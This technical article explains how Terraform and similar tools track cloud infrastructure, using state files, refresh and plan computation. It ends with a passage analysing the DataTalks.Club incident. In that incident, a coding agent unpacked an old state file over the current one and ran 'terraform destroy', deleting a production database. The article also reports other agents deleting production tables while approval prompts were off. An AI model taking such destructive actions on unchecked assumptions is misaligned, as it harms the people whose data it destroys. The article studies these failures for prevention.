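# State awareness for AI agents that operate infrastructure: what exists, what is production, and what is safe to change

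## Infrastructure as code and the agents that operate it

Companies now let AI agents create, alter and delete the cloud servers and databases their services run on. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) lists three public cases, from July 2025 to April 2026, in which an agent deleted a production database, meaning one that real users depended on.

An agent here is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line, to take a series of actions towards a goal. *Planarian* (2026), a paper on managing agent state, describes the loop run by the harness, the program around the model. The harness gives the model the task and a record of what has happened so far, checks the model's output for a tool to use, runs that tool, and adds the result to the model's input for the next turn. Some tools act on files and programs on the local machine. Others connect to services over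 the network, and if the service belongs to a cloud provider, a single line of the model's output can create or delete a server.

### Resources, and four ways to reach them

A cloud provider, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud, rents out individual units of computing called resources, including servers, databases, networks and storage volumes. Most of the servers are virtual machines, each of which uses part of a physical computer but behaves like a whole one.

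Cloud customers send requests to the provider's application programming interface (API), a fixed set of operations that a program can call over the internet, instead of handling the hardware themselves. *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic types: a "get" request retrieves information about a resource, while "post", "put" and "delete" requests create, update and destroy one. Anything a customer can do in the cloud ultimately consists of such requests. Few people write them by hand, because even one resource may need a long sequence of them, with authentication, retries and waiting in between. Operators instead use one of four more convenient methods.

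The web console is the provider's website, where an operator clicks through menus and forms. A command line interface offers the same operations as typed commands, which suits quick one-off jobs. A software development kit is a programming library that lets a program in Python or Java create a server with one function call. With all three, the operator decides on each step. With infrastructure as code, the operator instead writes text files that describe the resources wanted, and a tool works out which API requests will make the current infrastructure match the files.

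An example from Yang and Bhatnagar's paper shows how much work infrastructure as code saves the operator. Azure sells virtual machines as "standard" or as "spot" (cheaper capacity that the provider can take back), and an operator who wants to move from standard to spot has to replace the existing machine. At the console or the command line, the operator saves an image of the machine, deletes the machine and creates a new one from the image. With infrastructure as code, the operator edits one attribute, and the tool deletes and recreates the machine. This is convenient, but it also means that a very small edit to a text file can cause a machine to be deleted.

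Agents can use all four routes. Yang and colleagues built a prototype agent for each and tested them on Azure virtual machine tasks. The models were of the GPT-4 generation, so the success rates are out of date, but the difference between creating and changing resources is still of interest. The agent that clicked through the console succeeded in a third of its attempts to create something new and two thirds of its attempts to change something that already existed, which the researchers attributed to the console displaying the existing settings. The infrastructure-as-code agent succeeded in every creation task but only a third of the changes. It kept a record of the existing resources, but the whole record did not fit in the model's context window. There were only three tasks of each type, so these results are at most a hint that agents are better at making changes when they can see what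 already exists.

AWS, Azure and Google now all sell such agents as services for running and troubleshooting cloud systems, as Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management*. These agents work on the same resources as the human staff, often at the same time.

### Terraform and an agent with a shell

HashiCorp's Terraform is the most widely used infrastructure-as-code tool. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2025) puts its market share at 62 per cent, citing a vendor's report. OpenTofu and Pulumi are similar tools. Terraform's three most important commands are `terraform plan`, which previews the actions that would bring the cloud into line with the text files; `terraform apply`, which carries out those actions; and `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything Terraform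 has recorded as under its management.

An agent with a shell, the program that runs typed commands, can issue all three. It can also skip Terraform and use the provider's command line interface, or write a short script that calls the API directly. Each method requires a credential, which is a password, key or token that the API accepts as proof that the sender may make the request. Credentials are commonly stored in files or settings on a developer's machine, and an agent running there can generally use whatever the developer can. A deletion request with a valid credential looks the same to the provider whether a person or a model wrote it.

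An agent can gain power over production through two separate conveniences, without anyone deciding to grant it. In a case from *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026), three developers on one team had switched off the prompt that asks a person to approve each command, because it slowed them down. Their machines also held credentials that could reach production databases. During routine debugging, two of the agents deleted production tables. Both were scratch tables that the developer had recently made and meant to rebuild, so the team lost nothing. The paper presents the case as an anonymised illustration and makes no claim about how common the arrangement is.

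### Configuration, state file and live infrastructure

Terraform users work with three representations of the same system, and many problems come from confusing them.

The configuration is the set of text files that describe what should exist. People or agents write it, and a team usually keeps it with the rest of its code. A configuration can be valid even if nobody has built the system it describes yet.

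The state file is Terraform's record of what it manages. HashiCorp's *State*, a page of the Terraform documentation, says the file's main purpose is to store bindings, each of which links one entry in the configuration to one real object at the provider. HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State* gives the example of a server called "foo" in the configuration and identified as i-abcd1234 in AWS. Without the binding, Terraform could not determine which of a company's servers an edit to "foo" should affect.

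The live infrastructure is what exists at the provider: the running machines, the disks that hold data, and the monthly bill.

Right after a successful `apply`, the configuration, the state file and the real infrastructure should match for everything Terraform manages. They can later diverge even if nobody makes a mistake and nothing fails. Suppose the configuration specifies three servers, Terraform builds them, and a colleague adds two more through the web console during a busy night. The configuration and the state file still list three servers, but customers are using five.

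A cloud provider has all the information about a customer's infrastructure, but not in a form the customer can simply request. Yang and colleagues explain in the reconciliation paper that the cloud has no central view of a customer's infrastructure, that each kind of resource has its own API operations, and that an operator has to know a machine exists before asking about its condition. The last claim is a little too strong as a general rule, because providers offer commands that list existing resources. But a list may cover only virtual machines, or only one region, so the operator still has to know where to look and combine the results.

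Doing so is also slow. HashiCorp notes that many providers have no way to query several resources at once, that each query takes hundreds of milliseconds, and that providers nearly always limit the rate of requests. At 300 milliseconds each, a thousand queries sent one after another would take five minutes, during which some of the answers could go out of date. Commercial products that scan whole accounts to build an inventory run into the same limits. Providers also keep audit logs of changes, however they were made. These logs don't list what exists now, though a patient reader can use them to work towards such a list.

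The problem is partly organisational. In a large company, one team manages the network, another the computing capacity and a third the security rules, and Li and colleagues observe that each acts without a complete view of what they share. The provider sees every team's requests but not the purpose behind them, so the record of what exists is held separately from the knowledge of what it is for.

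### State awareness

State awareness is knowing, at the moment of acting, what exists, what is production, and what is safe to change. An operator can know one of these and still be wrong about another.

Finding out what exists is more mechanical than finding out what is production or what is safe to change. An operator with enough credentials, time and care could do most of it through the API.

Whether a resource is production depends on who relies on it. An environment is a separate copy of a system that a team keeps for one purpose. Real users depend on the production environment, while a staging environment is for trying out changes before they reach those users. (Researchers who write about agents also use "environment" to mean everything an agent can act on.) A good staging environment closely resembles production so that tests are meaningful, and the settings that the API returns for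 two databases may therefore be nearly identical even though thousands of customers rely on only one of them. Many companies keep their environments in separate accounts with the provider, as AWS (2025) describes its customers doing. This makes production much easier to identify if everyone has kept to the division and the operator knows which account is which.

An agent can know what exists and what is in production and still not know what is safe to change. The scratch tables that the two agents deleted were in production, and deleting them was harmless, while deleting a staging server could destroy the only copy of a week's test results. Safety depends on whether the people responsible would permit the change, whether anyone could undo it, and whether the operator's information about the system is still current when the command runs.

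Human operators seldom work all this out from scratch. They may remember building the database or when someone last worked on it, ask a colleague, or have seen a diagram of the system, perhaps an old one. Yang and colleagues report that operators search code commits, support tickets and audit logs when they need to trace resources that Terraform has no record of. Operators also know about change windows, the agreed hours for risky work, and will hesitate to delete something outside those hours even if no software stops them. Li and colleagues call such practices external conventions, meaning that people follow them but the cloud interface does not enforce them.

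Some of the cues are visual. Since August 2025, administrators have been able to give an AWS account a colour that appears in the web console's navigation bar. AWS suggests red for production on every page that describes the feature, but for test accounts its documentation suggests yellow and its news blog light blue. So each company decides what its colours mean, and an account has no colour until an administrator picks one. The navigation bar has shown the account's name only since February 2026. Before that, according to AWS (2026), users had to rely on account numbers.

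An agent that starts a new session has very little of this. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, each session begins with a fresh context window, the text available to the model. Instruction files written by people and notes the agent has made from earlier corrections carry over. Anthropic describes the general problem in a post quoted by VentureBeat: "each new session begins with no memory of what came before." If nobody has written down that the account ending in 4471 is production, the agent starts without knowing it.

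An agent's access to the other sources varies. It can read tickets and diagrams if someone has connected it to them, and it can read them much faster than a person could. It can ask its user, who may not know the answer or may be unavailable. It cannot take a change window into account unless the hours are written somewhere it will look. The coloured banner appears in the web console, so an agent at the command line does not see it. Administrators can set the colour through a program as well as by hand, so an agent could presumably look it up, but it would first have to think of doing so, whereas a person at the console sees the red banner without looking for it.

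Li and colleagues conclude that better models alone will not close this gap, because a better model still reasons from whatever context and feedback the system gives it. They have an interest in this conclusion, since they are building a coordination layer for cloud agents. It seems right for facts that exist only in a colleague's head, which cannot be inferred from the API's replies. However, a more capable agent might notice sooner that it is missing something and ask.

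People get this wrong too, so agents should not be compared with an operator who never makes mistakes. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes the best-known example. GitLab, which hosts software projects, ran a primary database and a standby copy on machines whose names differed by a single digit, db1 and db2. The standby had fallen behind, and an engineer was trying to rebuild it. The copying tool normally waits silently until the primary starts sending data, but the company's written procedures did not make this clear, and a colleague who knew it was not around. The engineer suspected that earlier attempts had left stray files on the standby, and tried to delete its data directory but ran the command on the primary. The engineer noticed within a second or two, after about 300 gigabytes had been deleted. GitLab estimated that users lost at least 5,000 projects,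 5,000 comments and roughly 700 accounts. Its list of repairs included changing the shell prompt on every machine to show more clearly which host and environment an engineer was working in.

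## What a state file records and how a plan is computed from it

Terraform works out what to create, change and delete by comparing the configuration with the state file, so errors in the file affect the plan whether a human or an agent runs it. The file is JSON text, which Terraform saves as `terraform.tfstate` in the directory where the command runs unless a team sets up shared storage. HashiCorp recommends shared storage, partly because a team that loses the local file can lose its whole record of the infrastructure.

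### The fields of a state file

This invented and slightly shortened fragment records one web server:

```json
{
  "version": 4,
  "terraform_version": "1.5.7",
  "serial": 41,
  "lineage": "6f0c2b1e-93d4-4a57-8c1b-2e7d5a90f3c8",
  "resources": [
    {
      "mode": "managed",
      "type": "aws_instance",
      "name": "web",
      "provider": "provider[\"hashicorp/aws\"].ohio",
      "instances": [
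        {
          "attributes": {
            "id": "i-0a12bc34de56f7890",
            "instance_type": "t3.large",
            "private_ip": "10.0.1.15"
          },
          "dependencies": ["aws_subnet.main"]
        }
      ]
    }
  ]
}
```

The state file links a resource's `type` and `name` to its `id`. The type and name together form `aws_instance.web`, the server's address in the configuration. The `id` is AWS's identifier for the real machine. If somebody changed one character of the `id` by hand, Terraform would apply every later edit of `web` to a different machine, or to none.

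The `mode` is either "managed" or "data". Terraform can change and delete a managed resource, while a data entry only holds information that Terraform looked up. An agent that counts entries to estimate how much a destroy run would delete has to leave out the data entries.

Under `attributes`, Terraform keeps a cached copy of the resource's settings, including some that are known only after the resource is created, such as a server's network address. The cache may also contain passwords. Terraform can hide sensitive values in its printed output, but Pulumi's *What Is Terraform State?* points out that the file stores them as readable text. (Pulumi sells a competing tool that encrypts them by default.) An agent that opens the file to find out what exists may therefore also read the database password.

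The `dependencies` field lists the resources that the server relies on, here a subnet (a section of a private network), but not what relies on the server. Searching the other entries can reveal some of that, but it will miss any application that has no entry, even one that many customers use.

Terraform manages each cloud through a plug-in called a provider. A resource's `provider` field identifies the provider configuration that Terraform last used for it. A company with servers in Ohio and Oregon might have two AWS provider configurations, one for each region, and the field shows which one applies to a given server.

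HashiCorp's source code for Terraform 1.5.7 defines several more fields that appear only when needed. A `status` of "tainted" marks a resource for replacement at the next apply. A `deposed` key marks an old object that Terraform has replaced but not yet deleted, so it may still be running and costing money. No field is reserved for a resource's environment, owner or purpose. Teams can put these in tags, which are labels attached to a resource and recorded among its attributes.

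The `version` field at the top of the file is the version of the file format. *Terraform state schema*, a thread on HashiCorp's forum, explains that this format can change between releases. Scripts and agents are therefore better off running `terraform show -json`, which prints a subset of the same data in a format that HashiCorp has promised to keep compatible.

The serial number goes up each time Terraform writes a changed version of the state. Suppose two engineers each save a plan while the serial is 41. One applies her plan, and Terraform writes a new snapshot with serial 42. When the other tries to apply his, Terraform rejects it because the serials differ.

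The lineage is a random identifier that Terraform generates with the first snapshot and copies into every later one. On the same forum, coolbreeze asked in *Importance of 'lineage' in Terraform state file* when the value changes, and the answer was that it should never change for a given state. Up to version 0.8, users typed the location of the state file on the command line, and the lineage check caught attempts to overwrite the production state with the staging one. Newer versions usually read the location from the configuration, which makes that mistake less likely.

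HashiCorp's *State Storage and Locking* describes uploading a state file by hand with `terraform state push` as extremely dangerous. Terraform rejects the upload if the file's lineage differs from the stored copy's or if the stored copy has a higher serial. Adding `-force` disables both protections, and an agent trying to clear an error message could easily add it.

Serial and lineage only distinguish one snapshot from another. A file can have the right lineage and the highest serial and still omit half of a company's servers. If a colleague deletes a server through the web console between a plan and its apply, the serial stays the same. HashiCorp's *Provisioning Infrastructure with Terraform* confirms that Terraform can carry out a saved plan even if the real infrastructure has changed since. A new directory with no state file has no earlier lineage or serial to compare, so neither check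 can fail.

### Why Terraform needs a record of its own

Early prototypes of Terraform had no state file. They inspected the cloud afresh on every run and used tags to find the resources that belonged to each configuration entry. According to HashiCorp, this caused problems because some resource types do not support tags, and some cloud providers do not support them at all.

A tag search would miss any resource that cannot carry a tag, so Terraform would try to create that resource again on every run. HashiCorp calls this the first major problem and does not list the others. Another could arise if an engineer copied a server together with its tags, because the search would then return two candidates for one entry.

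The bindings avoid this as long as each real object has exactly one. Terraform can guarantee that for objects it creates, because it records their identifiers when it creates them. Anyone who imports an existing object into the state file has to make sure that no other entry already refers to it. HashiCorp warns that Terraform "may behave unexpectedly" if two entries refer to the same object.

Terraform keeps the most recent set of dependencies in the state file so that it can delete resources in the right order. When it creates resources, it can take the order from the configuration. A server's entry mentions the subnet it belongs to, so Terraform builds the subnet first. To delete both, Terraform has to remove the server first, but by then the operator has usually deleted both entries from the configuration, including the reference that gave the order.

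HashiCorp considered building general ordering rules into Terraform, such as "servers go before subnets", instead of storing a list of dependencies. Terraform would have needed such rules for every resource type at every provider, and for dependencies between resources at different providers. The stored list is much simpler, but it omits any dependency that the configuration doesn't show. HashiCorp's *Resource Behavior* describes an access policy that must exist before another resource will work, although that resource's entry never mentions the policy. A person has to declare such a dependency explicitly.

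Deletion is also the reason for the provider pointer, which Terraform uses to find the right plug-in settings for an entry that is no longer in the configuration. Terraform does not store the settings themselves in the state. According to a reply in another forum thread, *How to destroy if the configuration is different from the state file?*, Terraform will probably be unable to finish deleting the resources if an edit removes those settings as well.

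Terraform could do without the cached attributes more easily than any other part of the state file. HashiCorp describes them as a performance feature, which matters mainly for companies with a large number of resources.

### Refresh

By default, Terraform checks the state file against the cloud before it computes a plan. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, Terraform reads the current settings of the objects it has on record, compares them with the configuration, and proposes changes. In the first step, called the refresh, Terraform queries the provider's API for the object identified in each binding. If the object exists, Terraform updates the cached attributes. If the API returns no such object, Terraform normally drops the binding.

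During a refresh, Terraform checks only the resources already listed in the state file. It can correct or remove their entries, but it cannot add an entry for a resource that is in the account and missing from the file.

During a plan, Terraform holds the refreshed values in memory. HashiCorp's *Run a refresh-only operation* notes that Terraform saves them only when an apply completes. To update the state file without changing infrastructure, an operator can run `terraform apply -refresh-only`. Since version 0.15.4, Terraform has listed the differences it finds under the heading "Objects have changed outside of Terraform". Before that, according to IBM's *New Feature*, it updated its records silently.

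When Terraform looks for an object in the wrong place, it gets the same result as if the object did not exist. HashiCorp's *Use refresh-only mode to sync Terraform state* demonstrates this with an exercise in which the reader creates a server in the AWS region us-east-2, changes the region setting to us-west-2, and runs a refresh-only plan. Terraform looks up the server's identifier in the new region, finds nothing, and reports that the server "has been deleted", although it is still running in us-east-2. If the reader approved the proposed update, Terraform would remove the server's binding from the state file and no longer manage the server.

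HashiCorp's *terraform refresh command* warns that running the older `terraform refresh` command with the wrong credentials can remove every tracked object from the state file, because the command saves its results without asking for confirmation. HashiCorp has deprecated the command, but it still works, and an agent that learned Terraform from old tutorials might well use it.

Sometimes the refresh fails instead. In *Reconcile destroyed resources*, knutwannheden described Azure resources that someone had moved by hand in the web portal. Terraform tried to read them at their old location and stopped with an error. The reply was that Terraform makes a best effort, but a provider's error messages do not always show whether an object is gone. For an agent, the error is arguably the better outcome, because the run stops before Terraform can act as if the resources had been deleted.

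### The plan as set arithmetic

Let C be the set of entries in the configuration, and let S be the set of bindings that survive the refresh. Terraform can compare the two directly because both use addresses such as `aws_instance.web`. HashiCorp's rules for an apply then come down to this:

- Terraform creates whatever is in C but not in S, written C \ S.
- It destroys whatever is in S but not in C, written S \ C.
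- For whatever is in both, written C ∩ S, it compares the settings. Where they differ, it updates the resource in place or, if the provider's API does not allow that, destroys the resource and creates a new one.

When Terraform computes a plan, it ignores any real object that no binding in S points to. The object will not appear in the plan, and Terraform will not change or delete it. If the configuration describes that object, Terraform will try to create a second one.

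Because Terraform matches resources by address, renaming one in the configuration can cause Terraform to replace it. Suppose an agent renames a server from `web` to `frontend`. The old address is now in S but not in C, and the new one is in C but not in S, so Terraform plans to destroy the working server and build another. Adding a `moved` block to the configuration to declare the rename prevents this.

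Likewise, if an operator deletes an entry from the configuration, the next apply deletes the real resource. An operator who only wants Terraform to stop managing the resource has to use a `removed` block, and OpenTofu lists "forget" as a separate action for this case.

A destroy run follows the same rules. HashiCorp describes it as equivalent to removing every resource from the configuration and then applying. C is then empty, so there is nothing to create and S \ C is all of S, which means Terraform deletes everything the state file lists.

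Removing a resource from the configuration therefore does not protect it from `terraform destroy`. In the forum thread on destroying with a changed configuration, a user asked what would happen if a colleague had removed three resources from the files without applying the change. The replies confirmed that Terraform would still delete everything in the state file, including those three resources. An agent that reads only the configuration can therefore miss resources that a destroy run will delete.

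### Eight resources and three state files

Suppose a company runs six production resources: a network, a subnet, a set of firewall rules, a web server, a database and a storage bucket. An agent must add a cache and a message queue. The configuration lists all eight resources, and the settings of the existing six match it exactly.

The correct state file has six bindings. The empty file has none, perhaps because the agent is working on a new laptop and the real file is on an old one. The stale file is a copy from last spring with five bindings. Since then the team has replaced the web server with a new machine and added the storage bucket. When Terraform refreshes the stale file, it finds that the old web server no longer exists and drops that binding, leaving those for the network, the subnet, the firewall rules and the database.

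| State file | Bindings after refresh | Result of `terraform plan` | Result of `terraform destroy` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 6 | 2 to add, 0 to change, 0 to destroy | 6 to destroy |
| Empty | 0 | 8 to add, 0 to change, 0 to destroy | nothing to destroy |
| Stale | 4 | 4 to add, 0 to change, 0 to destroy | 4 to destroy |

With the empty file, an apply would create only six of the eight planned resources. AWS requires bucket names to be unique, and database names to be unique within an account and region, so it would reject the second bucket and the second database. It allows a second network, subnet, set of firewall rules and web server, so Terraform would create those four duplicates along with the cache and the queue, and report two errors. The company would then have twelve resources, and the new state file would list only the six new ones.

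Running destroy at that point would delete only the newly created resources and leave production unchanged. If someone first replaced the new state file with the correct old one, the same command would delete all six production resources. The next section describes how a mix-up between state files also led to the loss of the production database at DataTalks.Club, an online course platform.

A destroy run that uses the stale file can be incomplete and still do the worst of the damage. Terraform would delete the database, and the company's data with it, unless deletion protection stopped it. AWS would probably then refuse to delete the firewall rules, the subnet and the network because the new web server, which the file does not list, is still using them, but those parts are easy to rebuild.

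Of the three state files, the correct one is the most dangerous for a destroy run. Its accuracy helps only if the operator also knows that the six resources it lists are in production.

### Output lines that reveal a wrong state file

The first clue that the state file is wrong appears before the plan. As Terraform refreshes each managed resource, it prints a line such as `aws_instance.web: Refreshing state...`, followed by the resource's identifier. In the example, the correct file produces six of these lines, the stale file five and the empty file none. With the stale file, Terraform may also report that the web server "has been deleted" even though the website is still working.

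The summary line is easier to spot. If a task adds two resources, the plan's summary should show "2 to add", and any higher number means that the state file is missing something. Ratier (2016), in *Terraform plan wants to add already existing resources*, posted a plan whose summary line was "Plan: 146 to add, 5 to change, 8 to destroy". Most of the 146 resources already existed. When Ratier's team tried to apply the plan to one of them, a storage bucket, AWS returned an error because the bucket was already there.

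Martin Atkins, a Terraform contributor who answered the post, wrote that every explanation he could think of involved Terraform no longer tracking the resources. The AWS region might have changed by accident, or an earlier run might have failed after creating a resource but before recording it. He suggested printing the entries with `terraform state show` and comparing their identifiers with the resources in AWS. An agent can do this in a few seconds for a single resource.

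For a destroy run with an empty state file, Terraform prints "No objects need to be destroyed". In the source code of version 1.4.7, the message also gives two possible reasons, which are that the user has not created anything yet or that someone has already deleted the objects outside Terraform. The message does not include the possibility that the state file might be the wrong one. An agent that relies on the message could report a successful clean-up while everything is still running.

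A program can run some of these checks. In a forum thread titled *Terraform plan*, a user shows the machine-readable version of the summary, which gives the number of additions, changes and removals as separate fields. A wrapper script could stop the run whenever the additions exceed the number of entries in the latest edit. HashiCorp's *JSON Output Format Overview* says that a saved plan includes the prior state, so the script could also check whether the database is in it. Terraform's exit code is much less useful, because even its detailed form shows only whether there are changes and is the same for two additions as for eight.

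All of these checks need an expected number from outside the plan. Terraform should print "8 to add" for a new project with eight resources, and an agent in a fresh session may have no reason to think the project is old. The counts also don't distinguish between environments. If staging has the same six resources under the same addresses, a plan with the staging state file may also show "2 to add". Only the identifiers, or settings that differ between the two, would show which environment the agent is about to change.

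### Planning without a refresh

A refresh takes time, even though Terraform runs up to ten operations at once by default. Running ten at once would cut the earlier example of a thousand queries from five minutes to about thirty seconds, but a company with many thousands of resources would still wait for minutes and might exceed the provider's rate limit.

Large users therefore often use the `-refresh=false` option, which skips the refresh. HashiCorp says that "the cached state is treated as the record of truth" in these cases, and warns that the resulting plan may be incomplete or incorrect.

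The set S now contains every binding in the file, including those whose objects no longer exist. With the stale file from the example, Terraform would keep the binding to the old web server and plan three additions instead of four. Three is closer to the correct two, but the record is no more accurate, and Terraform would not report that the web server "has been deleted". If the agent then edited the web server's settings, Terraform would send the update to a machine that no longer exists.

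Skipping the refresh also hides changed settings. Suppose a colleague moved the database to a larger machine. With a refresh, the plan shows that Terraform would move the database back to the size in the configuration. This is a hazard, but the operator can see it and object. Without a refresh, Terraform compares the old cached size with the configuration, finds that they match, and reports no change.

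The `-target` option also saves time by restricting a run to chosen resources and their dependencies. HashiCorp advises against using it routinely, because drift elsewhere can go undetected, and recommends splitting a large configuration into several smaller ones, each with its own state. This keeps refreshes reasonably quick, but no single state file then describes the whole system, so an agent has to know which one it needs.

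### Pulumi, CloudFormation and Kubernetes

Other tools for managing infrastructure keep an equivalent record, but they store it in different places and compare it with different things.

Pulumi is the closest to Terraform. When a program declares a resource, Pulumi's engine checks its stored state for that resource and creates the resource if it isn't recorded there. With an empty state, it therefore creates duplicates, as Terraform does. By default Pulumi stores the state in its own online service, so a user is less likely to leave it behind on an old laptop.

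Terraform and Pulumi differ more over refresh. An answer in *I've read the pulumi architecture docs, but I'm not grokking*, a thread from Pulumi's community chat, states that "Pulumi does not diff against the cloud by default". Pulumi compares the program with the stored state unless the user requests a refresh. An ordinary Pulumi preview is therefore similar to a Terraform plan with `-refresh=false`, and an agent that moves from one tool to the other could easily trust it too much. The same answer explains that a refresh could not replace the stored state because the cloud often doesn't return enough to reconstruct what the user asked for. For example, a provider will usually accept a database password but not return it.

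In CloudFormation, AWS's own tool, users write a template and AWS creates the resources as a group called a stack. Packt's *Drift detection* describes the record as pairs of names, one from the template and one that AWS assigned to the real resource. AWS keeps these pairs itself, so operators have no state file to lose or confuse with an old copy. An operator who creates a new stack from the same template will still get a second set of resources, or errors where names collide.

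For a long time, CloudFormation's previews, known as change sets, compared the new template only with the previous one. If somebody had deleted a server at the console and the template had not changed, the change set showed nothing to update. A separate drift check could find the deletion, but only for resource types that support it. In November 2025, AWS (2025) introduced drift-aware change sets, which compare the new template, the last deployed template and the live resources, and can recreate resources deleted outside CloudFormation. The operator has to choose this type of change set, so an agent that follows older instructions will still get the two-way comparison.

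Kubernetes, a system for running software across a group of machines called a cluster, can keep the record on the objects themselves. Its command line tool, `kubectl`, attaches a note to each object with the configuration the user last applied. When a user applies a file again, `kubectl` looks in the cluster for a live object of the same type and name and updates it if it exists. Losing a local file therefore does not lead to duplicates. But deleting an entry from the files does not normally delete the object, because no separate list shows that the entry was once there. If `kubectl` is connected to the wrong cluster, it will update matching objects there without warning.

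## Whether the state file describes the right infrastructure

A state file can be accurate in every entry and still describe the wrong infrastructure for the task. An agent also needs to know which project's resources the file lists, which machine or storage location it came from, and when Terraform last wrote it. Terraform stores only part of this information. Neither the serial nor the lineage identifies a project by name, and no field identifies a machine. An agent that finds a `terraform.tfstate` in its working directory has to infer most of the rest from the file's location.

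### Missing, stale and mistaken state files

A missing state file has the same effect as the empty one in the earlier example. An apply run builds duplicates, and a destroy run deletes nothing. Moving to another computer can lose the record, and so can a bug. IBM's *v1.1.0/v1.1.1 Bug* describes two Terraform releases in which some apply runs reported success but saved an empty state file. Switching to a new workspace has a similar effect. Workspaces are named state files that share one configuration. In *How to manage Terraform state*, Brikman (2016) has readers create a server, switch to a new workspace and run a plan. Terraform proposes to create the server again because the binding is in the other workspace's file.

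A plan can recreate existing resources even when the state file is present. HashiCorp notes that some providers return "not found" for an unauthorised request, so a credential that can create a resource but not read it will produce such a plan on every run.

A stale state file describes the right project as it was at an earlier time. Brikman expects this problem wherever a team keeps its state in version control, because someone will eventually forget to download the latest copy and then undo or duplicate an earlier deployment.

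A state file can be complete and up to date but describe different infrastructure from what the operator means to change. Databricks' *Use local Terraform state only when lineage match* describes such a fault in the company's own deployment tool. If a user deployed to one destination and then to another from the same directory, the tool could reuse the first deployment's local state for the second.

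Whether a state file is the right one depends partly on the task. A working platform's state file is the one to use for updating that platform, but not for cleaning up after a failed deployment. At DataTalks.Club, a missing state file and then the use of the wrong one led to the loss of a production database within about an hour.

### The DataTalks.Club deletion

Alexey Grigorev founded DataTalks.Club, a community whose free courses have had more than 100,000 sign-ups, and he includes Terraform in the curriculum. He described the events of 26 February 2026 in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* and in a later interview with Rootly, *Hey Claude, where's my database?* The database belonged to the club's course platform on AWS and held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries.

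Grigorev was using Claude Code to move the website of a second project, AI Shipping Labs, to AWS. The agent advised him to create a separate Terraform project. He decided instead to add the site to the platform's existing project so that both could share a private network and a bastion host (the machine through which administrators reach a private network). He thought this would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The existing project already kept the platform's development and production setups in one state. The agent's advice was good, and it had the important fact, since the configuration files showed that a run in that folder might affect the course database.

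He was also on a new laptop. He assumed that the state file was in S3, AWS's file storage service, but it was on his old computer. The agent could have discovered this before it ran anything. A configuration that uses remote storage normally contains a `backend` block giving the location, and without one Terraform looks for the state file in the working directory. The agent would presumably have found neither the block nor the file. That is normal for a new project, but `aws rds describe-db-instances`, which lists the databases in an account and region, would have shown the course database already running.

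At about 10 p.m. the agent ran the plan, which contained around a hundred new resources. Grigorev had expected five or six. He had switched off the agent's permission prompts, so it was already applying the plan when he saw the number. He stopped it and asked why it was creating so much. It answered that Terraform had no record of any existing infrastructure. By then it had created some of the duplicates. The plan alone was enough to reveal the problem, because a hundred new resources did not fit the agent's task of adding one website to a working platform.

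Grigorev then told the agent to find and delete the duplicates with AWS's command line interface. According to the interview, he also told it to leave production alone and show him a list first, but he does not mention receiving one. A good list was probably available on the laptop, because Terraform records each resource it creates and the cancelled run should have left a new state file containing only the duplicates. `terraform state list` prints the resource addresses in such a file, and `terraform state show` prints each resource's identifier. AWS's audit log could have provided a second check, since every duplicate was less than an hour old.

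While the agent was deleting, Grigorev went to his old computer, archived the Terraform folder, including its state file, and transferred the archive to the laptop. He pointed the agent to it so it could compare the old resources with the new ones. The agent unpacked the archive into the working folder, where the old state file replaced the one from that evening without Grigorev noticing.

The agent could have compared the two state files without swapping them. It could have listed the archive's contents without extracting them, seen a second `terraform.tfstate`, and unpacked it elsewhere. Printing the resource addresses after the swap might not have revealed much, because both files came from largely the same configuration, but the lineage and identifiers would have differed.

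Around 11 p.m. the agent reported that it could not finish the deletions with its current method and would run `terraform destroy`. It argued that because Terraform had created the resources, "destroying them through Terraform would be cleaner and simpler than through AWS CLI". Grigorev found this logical and did not stop it. HashiCorp's *terraform destroy command* recommends previewing the effect with `terraform plan -destroy`, which would have listed the course database. By default, `terraform destroy` also shows its plan and waits for approval, but the `-auto-approve` option skips the approval step, and Grigorev's timeline mentions an auto-approve command.

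The course platform went offline. In the AWS console, Grigorev found that the database, the network, the load balancers, the bastion host and the cluster running the application were gone. AWS had also deleted the automatic snapshots he had counted on, along with the database.

He upgraded his support plan, which added about 10 per cent to his AWS bill, and the support staff found a snapshot he could not see in his own console. They restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. The course answers table alone had 1,943,200 rows. In the meantime, he had rebuilt other parts of the platform fairly quickly with Terraform because the configuration described them, but this could not restore the students' homework.

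### What the destroy run could reach

Grigorev writes that the command wiped out more than the temporary duplicates. The way Terraform works suggests that it deleted production and none of the duplicates, although neither of his accounts settles this. Once the old state file was in place, Terraform had bindings for production but not for the duplicates. The agent ran the destroy to remove the duplicates, but it would have left any that the agent had not already removed. By overwriting that evening's state file, the agent had probably also lost the best list of what still needed deleting.

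Running the same command in the same folder before the swap would have been a reasonable way to finish the cleanup, provided that the cancelled run had recorded everything it created. Terraform would have dropped the bindings for the duplicates the agent had already deleted, deleted the remaining duplicates, and left production alone.

*An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) gives the root cause as a small setup mistake on the new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates but not the deletion. While the production state file was still only on the old computer, running `terraform destroy` on the laptop could not have deleted the course database. It became possible when Grigorev corrected the original mistake by transferring the file to the laptop.

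### The false premise in the agent's reason

It is often a good idea to use Terraform to remove what it created, because it deletes things in the right order. An agent using AWS's command line has to work out that order itself. But Terraform's only record of what it created in earlier runs is a state file. If Terraform created a server, some state file once listed it, but that file may be on another computer or in an archive.

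The rule also failed to separate the duplicates from the production platform, because Terraform had created both, the duplicates that evening and the platform earlier. The agent's conclusion followed only if the state file in the working folder came from that evening's run. The agent did not state this assumption, which had stopped being true when the agent unpacked the archive.

The agent was better placed than Grigorev to notice. Grigorev knew what the archive contained but did not see where its contents went. The agent had run the command that put them there, so its session record should have included that step, unless the harness had shortened the record. Reading the state file's lineage or running the destroy preview would have directly tested whether the file described the right infrastructure.

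### Remote storage

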